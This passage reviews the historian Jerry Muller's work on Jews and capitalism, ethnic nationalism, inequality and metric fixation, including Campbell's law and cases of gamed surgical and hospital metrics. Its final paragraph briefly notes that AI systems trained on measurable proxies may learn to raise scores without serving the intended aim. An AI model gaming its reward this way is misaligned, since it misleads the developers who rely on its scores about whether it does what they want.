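The second essay discusses a puzzle raised by the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that Jews owed a great deal to competitive markets yet had often opposed them. Friedman reasoned that in a competitive market, a bigoted employer who turns away good workers loses money to one who hires them. Muller agrees that Jews did well under capitalism but doesn't criticize those who opposed it. In many places, only the labor movement and liberal intellectuals accepted Jews as equals. Many Jews had also absorbed the belief that trade was unproductive, and the Labor Zionists wanted to move them from commerce into farming and manual work.

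Muller's third essay is about Jews and communism. Few Jews were communists, but people of Jewish origin were prominent in several communist movements, and antisemites built the myth of "Judeo-Bolshevism" on that fact. In Russia, the Bolsheviks had little support in the Jewish labor movement at first. But their opponents carried out pogroms during the civil war, and many Jews came to see the Red Army as their only protection. In Hungary, young Jewish intellectuals helped lead the short-lived communist government of 1919. Peasants there, who knew Jews mainly as peddlers and moneylenders, directed their resentment of that government at Jews in general.

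The last essay relies on the social theorist Ernest Gellner to explain why economic success put Jews in danger. In the old empires of eastern Europe, ethnic groups had separate occupations, and rulers protected Jewish merchants as a source of revenue. Once trade and the professions opened to everyone, minorities accustomed to commerce and book learning did better than the children of peasants or nobles. Governments that claimed to represent the majority could then win support by dispossessing the minority.

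Reviewers on the left and elsewhere treated the book with respect. Writing for a progressive Jewish magazine whose readers like to think that Jews lean naturally toward socialism, Muraskin (2013) granted in *Jews and the Advent of Capitalism* that Muller makes a strong case for an affinity with capitalism. A weak point of the book is that Muller pays most attention to resentment among people who lost out, and less to businessmen who used antisemitism against competitors and unions. In Germany, people who were doing well provided some of the money for nationalist groups such as the Pan-German League.

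Muller returned to the subject in a 2015 lecture, which the German Historical Institute's *Capitalism and the Jews Revisited* (2015) summarizes. He said that Jews in Britain and the United States arrived in societies that were already commercial and could prosper without standing out, whereas in eastern Europe they often made up much of the commercial class. He attributed their success partly to a religious culture that valued education, but more to long experience as middlemen, social networks and a knack for leaving a line of business in time. The historian Miriam Rürup, commenting on the lecture, asked how much of this was specific to Jews, since other minorities and diasporas also valued literacy, and called for more comparative research. Muller makes some of these comparisons in his later chapter on nationalism, where he follows Gellner in grouping Jews with Greeks, Armenians, Parsees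 and overseas Chinese, but he does not test which of his causes mattered most in each case.

### Ethnic nationalism and its critics

Two years before the book appeared, Muller applied Gellner's theory to Europe as a whole in *Us and Them* (2008). He argues that postwar Europe was peaceful partly because ethnic nationalism had largely succeeded, and he disputes the familiar story that Europeans learned from two world wars to give it up. During the fighting before the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne, and then under the treaty itself, Turkey expelled almost 1.5 million people and Greece almost 400,000. Between 1944 and 1947, about twelve million Germans fled or were driven west. By Muller's count, Belgium and Switzerland were the only European states in 2007 without one overwhelmingly dominant nationality.

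He acknowledges that expulsion deprived countries of some of their most skilled citizens and left their culture more insular. But he thinks a shared ethnic identity makes people more willing to pay for one another's welfare, and he cites the Swedish Social Democrats, who presented their welfare state as a "people's home". He expects modernization to produce similar conflicts in former colonies, and concludes that partition may be the most humane lasting solution once communal violence has gone far enough.

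Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues, in *Is Ethnic Conflict Inevitable?*, accused Muller of the base-rate fallacy. Many violent conflicts are ethnic, but that does not show that ethnic difference usually leads to violence, because it leaves out the mixed societies that stay peaceful. They recommended *Better Institutions, Not Partition*, meaning governments that treat all groups impartially. Rosecrance and Stein (2008), in *Separatism's Final Country*, pointed out that the world has some 6,800 languages and dialects and about 200 states, so giving each language or dialect its own state would split the average country into 34.

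Muller replied to his critics, but he had already answered part of their criticism in his original article. He never proposed a state for every language, and he offered partition as a remedy for extreme cases. He also acknowledged that some multiethnic societies have little ethnic feeling and that autonomy can satisfy groups such as the Scots. The base-rate objection is harder to answer, because he mostly describes places that broke up. Later events have also given his argument little support. Belgium, which he thought was close to breaking up, has stayed together, and South Sudan fell into civil war two years after it separated from Sudan in 2011.

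In his later chapter on nationalism, Muller reports the historian Azar Gat's objection that Gellner generalized from east-central Europe and that national identity in places such as China and Japan is far older than industry. If Gat is right, Muller has more reason to think nationalism will last, but less reason to expect modernizing countries to repeat Europe's history.

### Inequality and the welfare state

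Muller's 2013 essay "Capitalism and Inequality" annoyed people on both the left and the right. Against the left, he argues that politics did not cause the rise in inequality and probably cannot reverse it. As formal barriers fall, he argues, differences in what people can do with their opportunities matter more, and families account for many of those differences. Around 1900 only 6.4 percent of American teenagers finished high school, which left many able people without a chance to use their talents. By 2013 about three-quarters finished, and the children who gained most from school were often those whose parents had prepared them for it. Educated people also increasingly marry each other, which widens the gap between households.

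He also partly blames finance. Professional managers of other people's money press companies for quick profits, which enriches executives and makes everyone else's job less secure. Between 1973 and 2001, average real income grew by 0.3 percent a year for the poorest fifth of Americans and by 1.8 percent for the richest fifth.

Muller tells the right that insecurity on this scale can turn people against capitalism, and that social insurance therefore helps sustain it. He defends Social Security, food stamps, Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act. He opposes preferential treatment for groups that do less well, and expects more from innovation than from redistribution, though he says some redistribution is necessary.

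Francis Levy, in HuffPost, called Muller "no slouch" on the history of markets but titled his response "Social Darwinism Redux". The title is unfair to an essay that defends food stamps, but the essay does invite suspicion. Muller lists ethnic groups by how well they do in school and at work, then says the explanations matter less than the fact that such differences persist. But the explanations matter a great deal for policy. If discrimination or bad schools cause part of a gap, opportunity is less equal than he assumes, and government has more to do. His own account of finance also suggests that some inequality comes from the way companies pay people, which laws can change. A reader on the right could complain that he calls for a "reasonably generous" welfare state without saying how generous, or how to stop it from growing.

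By 2020 he was criticizing mainly the left. In *The Neosocialist Delusion*, he accuses a movement that includes Jeremy Corbyn, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders of pursuing equality mainly through "punitive leveling". He says its members treat income, profit and wealth as public harms because they add to inequality. He had some grounds for this, since Sanders said in 2019 that billionaires should not exist. But Sanders also wanted to use billionaires' money for health care and housing, and in 2013 Muller had called it folly for the rich to refuse to give up some of their gains.

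Muller's position has stayed fairly steady, though his targets have changed. He wants a dynamic market economy, with a welfare state to make it bearable, and in 2013 he asked readers to reject "both the politics of privilege and the politics of resentment". He is conservative in his respect for family and inherited culture, and in his doubt that governments can make groups equal. But he also considers the welfare state an inherited institution worth keeping, which puts him at odds with much of the American right.

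## How did a historian of ideas come to write about metrics?

Muller came to the subject through an administrative job. In 2009 he became chair of his history department and managed other people for the first time. He hired and mentored colleagues, made sure the necessary courses were offered and dealt with the university's administration. He was content at first, but requests for statistics took up more and more of his time. In an account of the book for Rorotoko, he called the experience "irritating, not shattering", but it made him curious about the political and cultural forces behind so much measuring.

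### From a federal report to a chair's desk

In January 2018 Muller wrote in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that the requests had begun with a commission on the future of higher education convened by Margaret Spellings, the federal secretary of education. Its 2006 report called for more accountability and data. According to Muller, it also directed the regional accrediting agencies to make "performance outcomes" the core of their reviews. One of these agencies, the Middle States Commission on Higher Education, evaluates Catholic University every ten years under a mandate from the Department of Education. It demanded more metrics from the university, which turned to its department chairs for them.

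Muller found some of the results useful, such as a spreadsheet of the average grade in each course. But he says nobody read much of the rest, and the university had to keep hiring specialists to gather and process it. He led a year-long review of his department, which he thought worthwhile, and then came under pressure to add statistical appendices so that its report would look as rigorous as other departments'. He called this a data arms race. He argues that a business eventually stops measuring because the cost cuts into its profits, but a university has no such limit.

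He also complained that new scales for rating graduating students added nothing to what grades already showed. Quentin Hardy, an editor at Google Cloud, objected in his Undark review, *Measure for Measure* (2018), that grades are themselves a badly abused metric in American universities, where a C is harder to find than an A. Muller could reply that a grade comes from a teacher who has read the student's work, but even teachers give higher grades when students' prospects depend on them, which is the kind of corruption Muller's book describes.

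### Steps to the book

The titles in Muller's vita suggest that he was interested in failures of knowledge before he became chair. He published "Our Epistemological Depression" in January 2009. In April 2015, near the end of his term, he gave a seminar at the University of Maryland on "The Costs of Accountability", and The American Interest published an essay with that title later that year. In October 2016 he spoke to his own department on "From Intellectual History to Public Policy", and in February 2017 he lectured to economists at George Mason University on Hayek and the misuse of performance metrics. *The Tyranny of Metrics* came out in February 2018. The Taubes biography did not come out until 2022.

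A month after the metrics book appeared, Muller published an essay in Project Syndicate called *The Metric God That Failed*, a title adapted from that of his first book, on Freyer. He was now asking why capable managers kept their faith in methods that, in his view, had often failed, a much milder version of the puzzle behind the Freyer book.

In 2015 Muller was still calling his target the "culture of accountability", but by 2018 he had settled on "metric fixation". He defines the term in the first chapter of *The Tyranny of Metrics*, available from Barnes & Noble as *The Argument in a Nutshell*, as three beliefs: that numbers can replace judgment, that publishing them ensures an institution is doing its job, and that rewards and penalties, in money or reputation, are the best way to motivate people. He reserves "fixation" for cases where people keep holding these beliefs despite the bad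 results.

Muller thinks the word "accountability" makes these beliefs easier to accept, because it can mean being responsible but also suggests being countable. People who confuse the two meanings conclude that an institution is responsible only if someone can count what it does.

### A history of the belief

Muller traces payment by results to Victorian Britain. In 1862 the Liberal politician Robert Lowe, who had recently helped to create modern company law, proposed to fund schools according to how well their pupils answered an inspector's questions. A school would lose a small sum for each child who failed or stayed away. The critic Matthew Arnold, who worked as a school inspector under Lowe, argued in print that children learn to read well through general cultivation, not narrow drill. He predicted that schools for the poor would lose money because their pupils would more often be absent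 or fail. Muller already knew Arnold's work well because he had taught it in his graduate course on religion and political thought.

The next step came from industry, where Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", timed each part of the work in pig-iron production and paid slower workers less per unit. He wanted managers to do the planning that workers had done for themselves. From the 1950s, business schools trained general managers who could supposedly run any organization with the same quantitative tools. Robert McNamara, who had taught at Harvard Business School and worked at Ford, brought this approach to the Vietnam War, where he measured progress by counts of enemy dead. Many generals knew the counts were inflated or invented.

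In The American Interest, Muller gives several reasons why the approach spread so widely after about 1980. Americans had come to distrust institutions in the 1960s, and numbers seemed to remove the need to trust the people in charge. Executives who moved between organizations needed figures they could understand without knowing the work. Fear of lawsuits made officials want records that looked objective, and the electronic spreadsheet made figures easy to produce. He adds that leaders from an established upper class tend to trust their own judgment, while people who have risen in a more open society are less sure of themselves and look for objective criteria.

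The last point is the most conservative in the essay and the most awkward for Muller's argument. Families that pass down confidence and knowledge of how to govern also pass down privilege, and people outside those families have good reason to prefer a published standard. In an article for Wharton's business site, Muller (2018) acknowledges that groups who have suffered from bias often equate judgment with prejudice, but he doesn't explain there how a return to judgment would protect them.

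To show how recent the change was, Muller asks readers to look up "metrics" in Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words appear in books. The curve climbs steeply from about 1985. Kip Sullivan, a lawyer who writes on health policy, reports in *Obsessive Measurement Disorder* (2019) that he got the same result. The chart is good evidence that the word became common, but Lowe and Taylor were tying pay to measured results long before then.

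### What numbers leave out

Muller's main objection to metric fixation comes from the history of philosophy. In "The Costs of Accountability" he draws on Michael Oakeshott, Michael Polanyi and Friedrich Hayek, who all distinguished knowledge that can be written down as general rules from practical or tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. Oakeshott's example is a cookbook that tells the reader to beat an egg, which only someone with kitchen experience knows how to do properly. He called people "rationalists" if they recognized only knowledge that can be written down, because only that kind seemed certain to them.

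Hayek argued against socialist planning on the grounds that knowledge is dispersed among many people, but he also said that a plan prevents people from discovering new uses for things and new goals to pursue. Muller applies both points to organizations. A manager who fixes targets in advance loses the benefit of what the staff know about their work and discourages them from finding better goals. Muller thus uses an argument against socialism to criticize private companies and right-wing governments. He quotes the historian Elie Kedourie, who was astonished in the 1980s that Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives wanted to control universities through performance indicators.

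Muller takes from the anthropologist James C. Scott, who has anarchist sympathies, the idea that such measures gain impartiality and precision "at the cost of accuracy". Scott also thought that schemes imposed from above wear down the skill and initiative of the people who have to follow them. Muller notes that Marxists make a similar complaint about "de-skilling". Gene Callahan, reviewing *The Tyranny of Metrics* for the Kirk Center, read it much as Oakeshott might have, describing metric fixation as one species of rationalism. Alan Jacobs, in The New Atlantis, went back further, to Aristotle's remark that written laws are always too general and need judges who can apply them with tact.

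### Surgeons and their scores

Tacit knowledge explains why a number may miss something important, and Muller uses Campbell's law to explain why the number often becomes a worse measure once people depend on it. In 1975 the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more decision-makers use a social indicator, the more it will be corrupted and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. People whose jobs depend on a score try to improve the score, even at the expense of the purpose behind it. The British economist Charles Goodhart independently reached a similar conclusion at about the same time.

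Surgical report cards are one of Muller's clearest examples. From the early 1990s, New York State published the rates at which patients died within thirty days of coronary bypass surgery. In principle, this let patients and hospitals favor the better surgeons and gave the others a reason to improve. The published death rates fell, but they covered only people who had surgery, so surgeons could also lower their rates by turning away the patients most likely to die.

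Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a surgeon sees a hundred patients. Ninety have a 1 percent risk of dying after surgery, and ten very sick ones have a 20 percent risk. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about three die, and the surgeon's score is a death rate of about 3 percent. If the surgeon refuses the ten sickest, the score drops to 1 percent. But if half of those ten then die without the operation, about six of the hundred patients die instead of three, even though the surgeon's score has improved.

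Officials can adjust the scores for how sick the patients were, which reduces the incentive to refuse very sick patients. Sullivan doubts that anyone can do this accurately enough. Muller points out that hospitals can exploit the adjustment by "upcoding", or recording a diagnosis as more serious than it is. The thirty-day limit also tempts hospitals to keep dying patients on life support until day thirty-one.

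For evidence beyond individual cases, Muller quotes a 2014 review of research on heart care by Paula Chatterjee and Karen Joynt in his essay for The American Interest. They found little evidence that public reporting improved care or patients' outcomes any more than measurement alone did, which supports Muller's view that publishing scores causes the trouble. They also concluded that public reporting leads doctors to avoid high-risk patients, but that its net effect remained unclear. That is a weaker conclusion than Muller's own summary, that the patients died while the metrics improved.

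Sullivan adds a later case. Since 2012, Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, has penalized hospitals when too many patients return within thirty days of discharge. Some hospitals responded by keeping returning patients "under observation", often on the same wards, so they would not count as readmitted. Sullivan also cites research, published after Muller's book, suggesting that the penalty program was increasing deaths among patients with heart failure.

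People also game metrics in business, where profit is supposed to be a clear goal. In 2011 the American bank Wells Fargo set its staff quotas for selling extra products to existing customers. Most employees could not meet the quotas honestly, and thousands signed customers up for services without their knowledge. The bank eventually fired about 5,300 people and paid $185 million in penalties.

### When metrics help

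Muller told Inside Higher Ed that his critique "is not of measurement as such", and that he does not oppose rewarding achievement or making information public. He thinks the effect of metrics depends largely on who uses them and for what. A police department can use crime reports to decide where to send its patrol cars. But if it promotes officers for lowering the crime rate, some will record serious crimes as minor ones or leave them out. Surgeons can learn from comparing results with one another, as long as the comparison doesn't threaten their income.

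Muller expects metrics to work best when the people who do the job help design them and when little money depends on the result. Rewards tied to scores can also work for simple, repetitive tasks, especially if people do them mainly for the pay. Even then, someone has to ask whether the figures are worth the time spent collecting them. He also accepts that standardized data can be better than personal experience. For example, a doctor facing a rare disease should rely on criteria drawn from many cases, because no single doctor will have seen enough.

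His best example of success concerns central lines, the tubes that hospitals insert into a large vein to deliver drugs and fluids. According to *What counts, and what gets counted* (Chivers, 2018), infections from these lines used to kill about 32,000 people a year in the United States. Doctors drew up a five-step checklist and monitored whether staff followed it, and infections fell by 66 percent in the hospitals that adopted it. Muller says this worked because it appealed to doctors' professional standards and their wish for their peers' respect, without threatening to punish them.

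Carmela Chivers, who reviewed the book for the Australian magazine Inside Story, thinks Muller left out something important. Many clinicians at first opposed the checklist as an attack on their autonomy, and before it was introduced, people commonly regarded the infections as inevitable. She argues that the deaths might have continued if hospitals had simply trusted experienced staff. This counts against Muller's confidence in professional judgment, because experienced people learned from the numbers that they were wrong. It does not damage his case against rewards and penalties, which played little part in the success he describes.

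### What the reviewers made of it

In 2015 Muller had quoted the critic Stefan Collini's attack on the language of accountability. Collini called Muller's book "hair-raising" in the London Review of Books and gave a British example of what Muller calls a rule cascade, in which an organization keeps adding rules to stop people gaming its metrics. The guidelines for the 2014 national assessment of university research had 789 numbered paragraphs and 23 pages of annexes. But Collini also noted that the book is a short introduction that does not engage with the technical literature, and that many specialists would be more positive about metrics.

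Collini's larger complaint is that Muller says too little about power. Collini sees metrics as a way for managers to control doctors, teachers and academics whose work they do not fully understand, and he calls accountability the "fig leaf" for this. Muller does discuss managers' distrust of their employees, but as a historian of ideas he mostly explains the spread of metrics by what people came to believe. Muller later moved some way toward Collini's view, saying he had realized after finishing the book that it describes management largely from the point of view of the people being managed.

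Sullivan agreed with nearly all of it and added some history from medicine. Reformers in the 1990s had expected patients to use report cards to choose their doctors and insurers. When patients ignored the report cards, the reformers turned to paying doctors and hospitals directly for good scores. Sullivan noted that Muller offered no political solution but didn't fault him for it, and suggested that doctors and nurses should lead the resistance. Opinion had already begun to shift. In January 2018, the month before the book came out, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare voted to stop recommending performance pay for individual doctors.

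Hardy was more critical. He wrote that Muller "depends too much on anecdotes", and thought the most valuable part of the book was the ten-step checklist at the end, which helps readers decide whether and how to use a metric. Muller had anticipated part of this criticism by calling his case studies "suggestive rather than definitive". That is a reasonable defense of a short book on seven fields, but he also says that metric fixation frequently fails, and a selection of striking failures cannot show how often. Critics of his essay on ethnic nationalism had made much the same objection. By 2019 many readers had written to tell him that things were even worse where they worked. Their letters suggest that the problem he described is widespread, but people who are happy with their performance targets have little reason to write.

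Chivers objected that Muller never properly explains how to judge performance without imperfect numbers. Muller does propose a method for universities. A chair or small committee should read a colleague's work and consult others in the department, and outside experts should give confidential opinions on major decisions such as tenure. Citation counts may help, but someone who knows the field has to interpret them. This method is much harder to apply to a police force or a hospital, where the public pays but cannot judge the work. Muller admits that some public institutions were run for the benefit of their staff, and that demands for accountability were an understandable response. He says much less about how outsiders could tell that an institution was being run this way if the professionals mostly judged one another.

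Campbell's law also applies to artificial intelligence. Developers often train a system to score well on a measurable proxy for what they want, and the system may learn to raise the score in ways that don't serve that aim. Muller was thinking of managers, though, when he mentioned algorithms in his 2018 Wharton article. He listed enthusiasm for big-data algorithms among the reasons human judgment had become unfashionable. In April 2019 he spoke on metric fixation at a University of Virginia conference about metrics and algorithms, seven years before he began writing about AI in his newsletter.
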